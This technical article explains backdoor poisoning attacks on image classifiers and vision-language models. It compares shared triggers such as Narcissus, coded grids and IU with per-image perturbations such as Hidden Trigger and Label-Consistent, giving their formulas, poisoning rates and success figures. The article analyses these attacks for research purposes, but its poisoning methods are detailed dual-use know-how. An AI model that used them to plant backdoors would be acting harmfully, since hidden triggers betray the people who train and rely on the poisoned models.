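# Shared and per-image perturbations in backdoor attacks on image models: generalisation and cost

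## How a backdoor is planted, and the two places where a perturbation is used

A backdoor attack on an image classifier tampers with its training so that the finished model handles ordinary images normally but assigns a class of the attacker's choosing to any image that carries a particular pattern. The pattern is called the trigger, and the chosen class is the target class. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey of the field by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), explains that the threat is practical because people who train models often get their images, their computing platform or a ready-made model from somebody else, and so give up some control over training. An attacker who only contributes images to a dataset has less power than one who runs the training platform, but altering training images is still the most widely adopted way to plant a backdoor, according to the survey.

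The alteration can be a crude stamp in a corner of the image or a perturbation, which is a faint change to the pixel values that the attacker computes by optimisation. The attacker can compute a separate perturbation for each image, or fit a single perturbation to many images at once and reuse it. This choice affects how much computation the attack takes, how well it works on images not used in the optimisation, and how easily a defender can detect it.

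### Training a classifier, and poisoning it

An image classifier is a function $F_\theta$ that takes the pixel values of an image $x$ and returns a list of probabilities, one for each class. The class with the highest probability is the model's prediction. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, often millions of numbers, and training is the search for good values of them. The trainer starts from a set of images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ and a loss function $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how far a prediction lies from the label, and looks for

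$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\theta(x_i), y_i\right).$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network. Instead, the trainer takes a small random batch of images, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which moving each weight increases the loss), moves every weight slightly in the opposite direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. Learning any feature of the pixels that predicts the label will reduce the loss, even if a person would think the feature irrelevant.

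Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) exploited this in *BadNets*, which the survey counts as the first backdoor attack in deep learning. Their simplest case used MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, in a spot that is always dark in the normal images. They added copies of randomly chosen training images with the trigger stamped on, gave the copies a false label and retrained the network. They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. On clean test images, the backdoored networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a normally trained network's. On triggered test images, they failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. A user who ran the usual check, on clean validation images, would not notice the backdoor.

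The association forms through ordinary training. For example, the training set might include poisoned copies of sevens, each with a bright corner pixel and the label 1. Thousands of clean sevens train the model to answer 7 for those strokes, and only the bright corner distinguishes the poisoned copies. Weights that respond to the corner by pushing the output towards 1 therefore lower the loss on the poisoned copies without affecting the clean sevens. More generally, *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) states that a sufficiently expressive model can learn both the relationship in the clean data and the one in the backdoor data.

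Gu and colleagues found that some of the filters (small grids of weights that slide across an image) in the backdoored network's first layer had become detectors for the trigger. They ran a second experiment on photographs of US traffic signs, where the trigger was a sticker-sized yellow square, bomb or flower that appeared at many scales and angles. They found no such filters there, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present. All three traffic-sign models classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and one of the models classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

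These experiments gave the attacker control of the whole training run, and in some of the digit attacks the researchers had to adjust training settings before the network would converge, which someone who only supplies images cannot do. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) showed that the attack does not need a malicious trainer. With a standard network and ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, about 75 poisoned images (0.15% of the set) were enough.

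### Dirty labels and clean labels

The poisoned digits above carry wrong labels, so the attack is dirty-label. A clean-label attack alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) still makes the same distinction. Attackers keep the labels correct so that the poisoned images are less likely to be noticed when someone inspects the training set. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set in which 100 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. Among the 300 or so images with the highest loss, they found about 20 of the poisoned ones, many of them plainly mislabelled.

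Correct labels remove that clue, but they also make the model less likely to learn the trigger. If a picture of a bird with a stamped corner has the label "bird", the model can classify it from the bird, so training does little to make it rely on the stamp. When the same researchers restricted the BadNets patch to images of the target class, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one of the ten classes, even with a quarter of the target class poisoned. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on the same dataset and with 25 poisoned images, a patch reached 88.12% success with dirty labels and 2.60% with clean ones.

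Much of the work on optimised perturbations starts from this failure. Because the label is fixed and the visible change must be small, the attacker has to make the pixel changes more effective. Turner and colleagues slightly degrade the natural features of each poisoned image before stamping the trigger on it, which makes the trigger easier to learn than those features. Their evidence for this is fairly direct. The trained model classified the poisoned images correctly, but its loss on the same images without the trigger stayed high throughout training. Zeng and colleagues optimise the trigger itself so that it already resembles the target class.

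### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Both remedies borrow from research on adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that make an already trained, honest model misclassify it. The idea is to turn the training procedure around, holding the weights fixed and following the gradient with respect to the pixels. The usual algorithm is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, each step is

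$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise the loss. $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only the gradient's sign, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes the attacker permits, and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest permitted image if the step goes outside them. Mądry and colleagues ran the procedure from 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based methods are unlikely to do much better. Their argument was empirical, and they called the general claim a conjecture, but it has held up. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes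 PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

Poisoning uses much the same loop, but the objective changes. To make a training image hard to learn, the attacker uses the formula unchanged, and Turner and colleagues run 100 steps of it for each image. To make a pattern look like the target class, the attacker instead minimises the loss for that class. For a shared perturbation, the attacker averages the gradient over many images and applies each update to one common pattern. For a per-sample perturbation, the attacker computes the gradient from a single image and applies the result only to that image.

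The attacker prepares the poison before the victim trains the model, so the weights $\theta$ in the formula do not exist yet. The attacker instead computes the gradient on a surrogate model, which he has trained himself or downloaded, and relies on the perturbation also working on the model the victim trains later.

### Budget, poisoning rate and success rate

The perturbation budget is the size of $\mathcal{S}$. It is usually a limit on how much each pixel value can change, written as a bound on the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the perturbation. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a common budget of 16/255 lets each value change by at most 16 levels.

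The perturbation budget can be larger at test time than in training, because people who curate a dataset may look at the images, while a deployed system must answer at once. Zeng and colleagues optimise their trigger within 16/255 for the training images, then triple its strength to 48/255 on the test images. Several of the attacks they compare against use a patch at full strength, 255/255, at test time. A quoted budget of 16/255 may therefore apply only to the training images. When Turner and colleagues trained on a faint trigger and tested with the full-strength version, the success rate rose to nearly 100% on every class where the faint trigger had reached 20%.

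The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker alters, and papers compute it over either the whole training set or the target class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 5,000 training images each, so 25 poisoned images are 0.05% of the whole set and 0.5% of the target class. The second figure is more informative for a clean-label attack, which can only alter images in the target class.

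The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues leave out images that belong to the target class anyway. If the test set holds $n$ images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the other classes, the rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\, c(x_i + \text{trigger}) = t \,\right],$$

where $c$ is the class that the model predicts, $t$ is the target class, and the term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The test images must also be new to the model. Some attacks aim to move only one source class into the target class, and their success rates count only images from that source. This is an easier test than moving images from every class, so the two kinds of figure are not comparable without some care.

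### The training perturbation and the test trigger

BadNets adds the same patch to training images to plant the backdoor and to test images to activate it. The glossary of Li and colleagues defines the trigger as the pattern that serves both purposes. But the two uses can be separated, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion about shared and per-image perturbations.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) separates the two uses most clearly. Each poisoned training image is a picture of the target class with its own perturbation of at most 16 levels per pixel. The perturbation makes the image's features in the network's intermediate layers similar to those of a picture from another class, the source class, with a patch on it. The patch never appears in the training data. At test time the attacker pastes that same patch onto any new image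 from the source class. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) also keeps the trigger out of the training images, and made this approach work on networks trained from scratch.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) instead uses a trained encoder network to produce a different pattern for every image, both in training and at test time. It defines an attack as sample-specific when $T(G(x_i)) \neq T(G(x_j))$ for every two different images $x_i$ and $x_j$, where $G(x)$ is the poisoned version of an image $x$ and $T(G(x))$ is the trigger in that poisoned version.

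There are two choices, then, and each can go either way:

| | One shared trigger at test | A trigger made for each test image |
|---|---|---|
| **One shared perturbation in training** | Narcissus, by Zeng and colleagues. The training perturbation itself must work on unseen images. | Possible in principle. The training perturbation itself does not go onto unseen images. |
| **A separate perturbation for each training image** | Hidden Trigger, by Saha and colleagues. The training perturbations never leave their own images. | The encoder of *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*. No perturbation is reused, but the encoder must work on unseen images. |

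Only the top left cell requires the training perturbation itself to work on unseen images. The Narcissus trigger is a pattern that the attacker optimises on images of the target class and later adds, magnified, to images of every other class. If the pattern had overfitted to the images used to optimise it, it would be less effective on new ones. The BadNets patch belongs in the same cell but can't overfit in this way because it isn't optimised. Its success on new images depends entirely on what the victim's model has learned.

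In the bottom left cell, whether the attack works on unseen images depends on how the model responds to the patch. A perturbation there has no further use once the victim has trained on its image, and it is never applied to another. Saha and colleagues still need the attack to work on new images, so they sample different source pictures and patch positions while optimising the poisons, to make the model respond to the patch wherever it appears. If the attack fails on a new photograph, this is not evidence that per-sample perturbations transfer badly between images. The difference between such a result and the success rate of a shared trigger therefore does not measure how well each kind of perturbation generalises.

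The top right cell is less familiar, but the definitions allow it. The attacker would plant one shared pattern and then compute a new perturbation for each test image. Each perturbation would have to activate whatever the model had learned from the shared pattern.

### Two meanings of "universal"

The word "universal" can also mislead, because in its older sense it refers to images. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is one small pattern that makes a clean, already trained model misclassify most images it is added to. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, call it a "ghost" backdoor because it has a similar effect although nobody tampered with the model. They note that an attacker can choose a backdoor trigger freely, whereas a UAP depends on the model, and that a backdoor trigger usually succeeds far more often, especially when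 the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. An optimised shared trigger lies between the two, since the attacker computes it much like a UAP and then also trains the victim's model to respond to it.

In the newer sense, "universal" refers to classes. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, use it for an attack that can send any image to any class, whereas earlier attacks had a single target. Their attack has a separate trigger for each class, in one version a small black-and-white grid that encodes a 30-digit binary number. Classes that a surrogate model represents similarly have similar codes, so learning one trigger helps the victim's model learn others. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, 2,000 poisoned images (0.16% of the training set, or two per class) gave an average success rate of 80.1% across all classes, compared with 0.1% for random grids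 with no such structure. With 8,000 poisoned images, the random grids reached 100%, slightly above the structured ones, so the advantage of the structure is that the attack can work at a lower poisoning rate. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, use "universal" in the same way for an attack with nearly invisible, class-specific perturbations, and report success of up to 91.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.16%.

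An attack can use the same pattern on every image without being able to target every class, and vice versa. Narcissus uses one pattern for all images but has a single target class, so it is universal only in the older sense. The grids of Schneider and colleagues are universal in both senses, because each grid stays the same on every image and the set covers every class. An attack that generated a new pattern for each pair of image and class could reach every class without a shared trigger.

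## Shared triggers: fitting one perturbation to many images

A shared trigger has to push very different images towards the same answer using the same pixel changes. The methods for finding one come, with minor modifications, from research on universal adversarial perturbations.

### The original algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation $v$ that meets two conditions:

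$$\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_x\left[\,c(x+v) \neq c(x)\,\right] \ge \rho.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, $c(x)$ is the class the model predicts for image $x$, and $\rho$ is the share of images the attacker wants the model to misclassify. The probability in the second condition is the fooling ratio, which is a looser measure than the attack success rate because it counts any change in the predicted class.

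The algorithm builds $v$ up one image at a time:

1. Start with $v = 0$ and a set of sample images.
2. Add the current $v$ to the next image. If the model's answer changes, leave $v$ alone and go on to the following image.
3. If the answer stays the same, find the smallest extra perturbation $r$ that carries the image, with $v$ already added, across the nearest decision boundary (the surface in pixel space where the model's answer switches from one class to another).
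4. Add $r$ to $v$ and project the sum back into the budget. With a limit per pixel, this means cutting any larger change back to $\epsilon$.
5. After each pass through the sample, measure the fooling ratio on it. Stop if it has reached $\rho$, and otherwise make another pass.

Step 3 is itself an optimisation problem. The researchers solved it approximately with DeepFool, an existing attack on single images that treats the model as locally linear and steps repeatedly towards the nearest boundary. The shared perturbation is therefore a running sum of per-sample ones, trimmed to fit the budget. A step that helps one image can undo the effect on an earlier one, so the algorithm makes several passes. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge.

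Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fitted one perturbation for each of six networks, using 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, and changing each pixel value by at most 10 levels out of 255. The perturbations fooled the networks on between 77.8% and 93.8% of these images. On 50,000 validation images not used in the fitting, the rate was at most 1.9 percentage points lower. A perturbation fitted to only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled one of the networks, GoogLeNet, on more than 30% of the validation images.

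The algorithm does not target a particular class, but most of the images that GoogLeNet misclassified ended up in a handful of dominant classes. The researchers suspect that these classes occupy large regions of pixel space. A backdoor attacker usually wants a particular target class, so he needs an objective that specifies it.

### Optimising the average loss

Shafahi and colleagues replaced the running sum with a single objective, the average loss over all $N$ sample images:

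$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\theta(x_i + v),\, y_i\right).$$

They solve it with projected gradient steps, each averaged over a random batch of images (128 in their experiments). The older algorithm computed each update for a single image.

The objective has a weakness. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no upper limit, so a perturbation that makes the model wildly wrong about one image could score better than one that makes it slightly wrong about hundreds. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap the loss that any single image can contribute. For a chosen target class $t$, the attacker turns the problem round and minimises:

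$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\theta(x_i + v),\, t\right).$$

This version does not need the cap because its loss cannot fall below zero. An image that the model already confidently assigns to $t$ therefore adds almost nothing to the updates, which depend mainly on the images that the model does not yet assign to $t$.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels, the untargeted version cut a network's test accuracy from 95.2% to between 13% and 14% with three of the four optimisers that Shafahi and colleagues tried. Plain stochastic gradient descent reduced it only to 42.56%. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) compared published methods on ImageNet and found the same advantage for direct optimisation. On the network VGG-16, the original algorithm reached a fooling ratio of 78.3%, while one of the survey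 authors' own methods, which updates the perturbation directly by gradient steps, reached 94.3%. On ResNet-152, the figures were 84.0% and 90.1%. The direct methods also take much less computation.

### Why one perturbation can serve many images

Let $s(x)$ be the score a model gives the target class for image $x$, and let $g$ be the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation $v$, a linear approximation gives $s(x+v) \approx s(x) + g \cdot v$. The best perturbation for one image therefore changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, increasing it where the gradient is positive and decreasing it where the gradient is negative.

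Suppose that images have only two pixels and that each pixel can change by at most 1. The gradient of the score is $(3, 1)$ for image A and $(-1, 2)$ for image B. The best perturbation for A is $(1, 1)$, which raises its score by $3 + 1 = 4$. The best for B is $(-1, 1)$, which raises its score by $1 + 2 = 3$. Separate perturbations therefore raise the score by 3.5 on average. A shared perturbation must change the first pixel in the same direction for both images, although their gradients have opposite signs there. The mean gradient is $(1, 1.5)$, so the best shared perturbation is $(1, 1)$. It raises A's score by 4 and B's by $-1 + 2 = 1$, an average of 2.5.

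Now take an image C that the attacker did not use, with the gradient $(2, -1)$. The shared perturbation raises its score by 1, as does the one fitted to A, which happens to be identical. The perturbation fitted to B lowers the score by 3. This result depends partly on the choice of images. If C had the gradient $(-2, 1)$ instead, the shared perturbation would lower its score by 1 and the one fitted to B would raise it by 3.

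Sharing a perturbation doesn't guarantee a gain on any particular new image, but it has an advantage in the average gain across images. Over a population of images with mean gradient $\bar g$, a fixed perturbation $v$ gains $\bar g \cdot v$ on average, which is largest within the budget when $v$ follows the signs of $\bar g$. A perturbation fitted to a single image follows the signs of that image's gradient, while one fitted to a sample follows the signs of the sample's mean gradient, which approaches $\bar g$ as the sample grows.

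The price of sharing also has a general form. For $N$ images with gradients $g_1, \dots, g_N$ and a budget of $\epsilon$ per pixel,

$$\epsilon \left\| \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \right\|_1 \;\le\; \epsilon \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \| g_i \|_1 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The left side is the average gain from the best shared perturbation (the norm of the mean), and the right side is the average gain from the best separate ones (the mean of the norms). This is the triangle inequality, and a different kind of budget only changes which norm appears in it. The two sides are equal when no two images disagree about the sign of any pixel. In the example, A and B disagree about the first pixel, and this accounts for the whole gap between 3.5 and 2.5.

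In a linear model with two classes, there is no gap between shared and per-image perturbations. The score is $w \cdot x + b$ for every image, so the gradient is always $w$, and the best perturbation for one image is the best for all of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues make the same point geometrically. The model's decision boundary is a flat plane, so the shortest paths to it from any two images are parallel. Images on opposite sides of the plane must be moved in opposite directions to change class, but an attacker with a single target class only needs to move them in one direction.

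Deep networks are not linear, so how closely their gradients agree across images has to be measured. If the gradients of 10,000 images pointed in independent random directions, their mean would be about a hundredth as long as a typical gradient, and a shared perturbation would gain almost nothing. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that if the directions to the boundary were unrelated from image to image, a universal perturbation on ImageNet would need a Euclidean length of about 20,000, whereas theirs had a length of 2,000.

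They also computed the smallest perturbation that changes the class for each of many validation images, scaled these perturbations to unit length and collected them as the columns of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix, which show how many independent directions the columns use, fell off much faster than for random vectors. Most of the useful directions therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. To test this, the researchers drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the leading 100 directions. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of images that they had not used to find the subspace. A random vector from the whole pixel space fooled it on 10%, and their optimised perturbation on 85%. The subspace thus explains a good part of the effect, and the rest comes from optimising the direction within it.

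The linear argument holds only for small changes, but separate perturbations can always do anything a single shared perturbation can do to a set of images, since they could all be copies of it. Shafahi and colleagues call the universal attack a more constrained version of the per-instance one. In practice, the constraint means that the perturbation has to be larger. They note that earlier universal perturbations on ImageNet used a budget of 10 levels, while 2 levels per pixel are often enough to do considerable damage when the attacker perturbs each image separately.

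Zhang and colleagues add another explanation, that a shared perturbation works on new images because it carries features of the target class by itself and does not depend on details of the image underneath. When they optimised a perturbation to send every image to the class "sea lion", a person could make out something like a sea lion in it. They also compared the model's output for an image plus a perturbation with its outputs for each of the two alone. With a shared perturbation, the combined output followed the perturbation, as if the image were noise, but this did not happen with a perturbation made for one image. This explanation fits with the gradient argument, since a feature that raises the target score in most images is also a direction that most gradients share.

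### Narcissus

A backdoor attacker can go further than this, because he also puts the pattern into the training data. Zeng and colleagues did so in their clean-label attack Narcissus, published in 2022. Their objective is the targeted one, with an unusual choice of images:

$$v^* = \arg\min_{\|v\|_\infty \le 16/255} \; \sum_{x \in D_t} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\text{sur}}(x + v),\, t\right).$$

$F_{\text{sur}}$ is the surrogate model, and $D_t$ contains only images from the target class $t$. If the target is "bird", the optimisation searches for a pattern that makes the surrogate more confident that images of birds are birds. Zeng and colleagues describe this pattern as pointing towards the inside of the target class. They argue that it depends mainly on where the target images lie and much less on the boundaries with other classes. This would explain why the attacker does not need to know the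 other classes. For example, someone who contributes his own photographs to a face-recognition dataset has plenty of pictures of himself but may not know who else will be in it.

Narcissus needs only target-class images from the victim's dataset, but its surrogate model also needs other images to learn from. Zeng and colleagues first trained the surrogate on public images from a related task that had no classes in common with the victim's. They used Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) when the victim used CIFAR-10, and Caltech-256, another photograph collection, when the victim used Tiny-ImageNet. They then fine-tuned the surrogate on the target-class images for five rounds. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 97.36% with this fine-tuning, 85.88% without any, and 83.80% with fifteen rounds. They attribute the drop at fifteen rounds to the over-tuned surrogate already having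 almost no loss on the target images, which leaves little for the trigger to improve.

After optimising the pattern for a thousand steps, the attacker adds it to a few randomly chosen target-class images and keeps their labels. At test time, the attacker triples the pattern's strength and adds it to an image of any class.

The objective does not measure whether the pattern works on images from other classes, although the attacker will use it on those images. The pattern still transfers to them in part if a strong feature of the target class also raises the target score in other images, as the UAP results suggest. The victim's training on the poisoned images and the stronger trigger at test time also help it transfer.

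On Tiny-ImageNet, Zeng and colleagues poisoned 50 of the 100,000 training images (0.05%), and the model classified 85.81% of triggered test images from the other classes as the target class, "bullfrog". Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 64.82% to 64.65%. With the same number of poisoned images, the earlier clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues had a success rate of 1.72%. The Hidden Trigger attack reached 2.51% and Sleeper Agent 4.00%, both on images from a single source class.

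Some details of the experiment reduce the contrast. With 200 equal classes of 500 images, the 50 poisoned images make up a tenth of the target class, twenty times the share in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Zeng and colleagues also ran the older attacks at a poisoning rate far below the 5% to 20% used in most earlier work. In their own CIFAR-10 tests, Turner and colleagues' attack and two simple clean-label ones all passed 90% once the attacker poisoned 70% of the target class, although accuracy on clean images of that class then fell from 94% to around 85%. The test-time budgets differed too, since Narcissus spreads its trigger over the whole image and most of the older attacks used a small patch. The experiment is good evidence that an optimised shared trigger needs far fewer poisoned images than an arbitrary one, but it does not show how large the difference would be if every attack had the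 same budget.

Narcissus still succeeded about 30% of the time on CIFAR-10 even with a perturbation budget of only 2/255 during training and the same 25 poisoned images. It also worked well when the surrogate and the victim's model had different architectures, with success rates from 82% to 100% over nine pairings.

### One trigger for each class

An attacker who wants to choose the target class at test time needs a set of shared triggers. Creating them by poisoning hundreds of images for every class would alter more than a tenth of ImageNet-1K. Schneider and colleagues avoided this with coded triggers.

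They pass 25 images of each class through a surrogate and record the activations in its last layer before the output. Linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which groups differ most, reduces each image's activations to 30 numbers. They average each number within a class and assign a 1 if the result is above the average over all classes and a 0 otherwise. These 30 digits are the code for that class. In the patch version, each digit becomes a black or white square of 8 by 8 pixels, and the grid covers 3.8% of the image. A fainter version divides the whole image into 30 coloured rectangles and blends them in at a strength of 0.2.

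This attack does not optimise the trigger's pixels. It uses the surrogate only to determine which classes share which squares, so the triggers cannot overfit to particular images. To test whether learning some triggers helps the model learn others, Schneider and colleagues gave 100 of the 1,000 classes exactly one poisoned image each and gradually added poisoned images to the other 900. The success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%, although they still had only one poisoned image each. With random grids, adding poisoned images to the other classes made no difference.

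The shared structure matters more as the number of classes grows. With 12,000 poisoned images, the coded and random grids both achieved success rates above 99% on 2,000 classes. On 4,000 classes, the coded grids reached 91.75% and the random ones 0.03%, and on 6,000 classes they reached 47.31% and 0.02%. The 30-digit codes are too short to give every class its own code, which kept the success rate on ImageNet-1K just below 96% however many images the researchers poisoned.

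The grids are easy to see. In IU, Lin and colleagues keep the class codes but use them to generate faint noise. They treat each class as a point in a graph and link classes whose codes differ in fewer than five digits, with stronger links for closer codes. A graph convolutional network, a type of neural network in which linked points exchange information, takes this graph and produces 1,000 noise patterns, each the size of a full image. Training adds every pattern to many ImageNet images and adjusts the network to lower two losses. The first is the cross-entropy between a surrogate model's output and the pattern's target class. The second penalises patterns that push the peak signal-to-noise ratio below 30 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 8 levels per pixel value. In effect, this fits 1,000 targeted universal perturbations together and encourages similar patterns for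 similar classes. The attacker then adds the patterns to training images and relabels those images, so IU is a dirty-label attack, like that of Schneider and colleagues.

The abstract of IU mentions success of up to 91.3% and poisoning rates as low as 0.16% in the same sentence, which reads like a single result. The detailed results show otherwise. At 0.16%, or two poisoned images per class, IU succeeded 72.0% of the time. The 91.3% belongs to a rate of 0.62%, or eight images per class, for which another experiment in the same paper gives 93.8%. The comparison with the earlier attack also needs care, because Lin and colleagues set IU against the blended triggers only. The black-and-white grids did better:

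| Poisoning rate on ImageNet-1K | Coded grid (Schneider and colleagues) | Coded blend (Schneider and colleagues) | IU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (2 images per class) | 80.1% | 0.4% | 72.0% |
| 0.39% (5 per class) | 95.5% | 74.9% | 85.8% |
| 0.62% (8 per class) | 95.7% | 92.9% | 93.8% |

IU comes close to matching the visible grids with triggers that are much harder to see. The links between classes are essential to this. When Lin and colleagues removed them, success at the 0.62% rate fell from 91.3% to 15.13%. With more visible noise, at 26 decibels, it fell only from 93.1% to 83.9%. The reinforcement between classes evidently matters more for faint triggers than for strong ones.

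The method also depends on having many classes. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten to link, IU had a 23.3% success rate at the lowest poisoning rate. The method also transfers poorly to some architectures when little of the data is poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.16%, patterns fitted on a convolutional network succeeded 79.35% of the time against a larger network of the same family, but only 5.10% of the time against a vision transformer. Raising the poisoning rate to 0.62% increased success against the transformer to 75.37%.

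### A trigger for any text

In IU, the attacker still has to choose the thousand targets before the victim trains. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) removes this restriction for vision-language models, which take in an image and produce text about it. The attacker poisons the model once and can then make a new shared trigger for almost any caption.

The attacker poisons a training image by pasting a small, visible picture into its top left corner and replacing the caption with a description of that picture. This requires no optimised perturbation. Because the pictures vary, the model cannot memorise one pattern and one answer, so it learns to describe whatever is in the corner and ignore the rest of the image.

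The optimisation comes later, when the attacker has chosen a text $z$. He finds a picture $r_z$ that matches the text, or has an image generator make one, and looks for faint noise that has the same effect as pasting in that picture:

$$v_z = \arg\min_{\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_x \left\| \Phi(x + v) - \Phi(x \oplus r_z) \right\|_2 .$$

Here $\Phi$ is the surrogate, a public image encoder that turns an image into a list of features. The symbol $\oplus$ means pasting the picture into the corner, and the noise $v$ is confined to the same corner. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over ordinary images, 80 of them in the main experiments. The trigger $v_z$ is fully shared, since the attacker fits it to this sample and then adds it unchanged to any image.

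With a budget of 16/255, the triggers succeeded on 86% of new images with LLaVA-1.6 as the victim model, and on roughly 78% to 82% with two other models. None of the target captions had appeared in the poisoning. The researchers counted a success when the model's caption was close enough in meaning to the target, as measured by an automatic similarity score. LLaVA-1.6 reached only 90% on this measure when shown the small pictures alone, so there was little room for improvement above 86%. On a clean model the same triggers succeeded 1.67% of the time, which means that the noise works through the backdoor and is not simply a strong universal perturbation. Two earlier attacks that tie each trigger to a fixed text during poisoning scored 0% on a text that had not been used in the poisoning.

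A separate test varied the sample size, though only for one trigger, which the researchers had picked because it worked well. When fitted to 80 images, the trigger succeeded on 86.25% of them and 64.80% of new ones. With 400 images, the rates were 88.75% and 80.67%. The larger sample barely raised success on the fitted images but closed more than half of the gap between fitted and new images, as one would expect if the mean gradient of 80 images is still a rough estimate. Blurring the corner of each image before adding the noise helped even more, presumably because it removes detail that interferes with the trigger. It raised success on new images to 95.00% for the trigger fitted to 80 images and 99.67% for the one fitted to 400.

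## Per-sample perturbations: optimising each poisoned image

Narcissus makes the trigger itself easy to learn. The best-known earlier clean-label attacks, published between 2019 and 2021, used an arbitrary patch as the trigger and instead perturbed each poisoned image separately.

### Why a correct label gets in the way

The loss function shows how little a model learns about the trigger from a correctly labelled bird that it already recognises. If the model gives an image's label the probability $q$, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log q$, and its derivative with respect to the label's score $z_y$ (the model's output before it becomes a probability) is

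$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_y} = q - 1 .$$

The derivatives for the other classes' scores add up to $1-q$. An image affects the network's weights in a training step only through the score derivatives. Once the model gives a poisoned bird image the label "bird" with $q = 0.99$, the image has almost no effect on any weight, including those that respond to the trigger. An image with the same trigger but a false label, to which the model gives $q = 0.01$, produces a training signal 99 times as large.

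*Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen et al., 2024) concludes that a clean-label attacker should put the trigger on images that are hard to classify, and can either look for such images or make them.

### Making the natural features harder to learn

The Label-Consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, from 2019, makes them. For an image $x$ of the target class $t$, the attacker computes

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\theta(x'),\, t\right),$$

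which is an ordinary adversarial attack on a training image. He then puts the trigger on $x_{\text{adv}}$ and keeps the correct label. The surrogate $F_\theta$ is a model that somebody has trained to resist adversarial perturbations, because perturbations computed on such models tend to look like real features of another class. The trigger is a black-and-white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels in a corner.

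The budget here limits the perturbation's Euclidean length to 300 in the main experiments. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so this is about 5 levels per value if the change is spread evenly. All the images the researchers inspected at this budget still matched their labels. With 75 poisoned images (1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the training set), the attack succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten target classes. Adding the same patch to unperturbed images of the target class was ineffective with fewer than 300 poisoned images.

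These figures are for a fully visible patch and training without data augmentation (the random flips and crops usually applied to training images). Augmentation made the one-corner trigger almost useless, presumably because crops cut it off and flips move it. Putting the pattern in all four corners fixed this, and the attack then worked better with augmentation than without. With a faint four-corner pattern of 16 levels, the attacker needed at least 300 images, or 6% of the target class. When Turner and colleagues poisoned the whole class, the model relied so completely on the trigger that it misclassified every clean image of that class.

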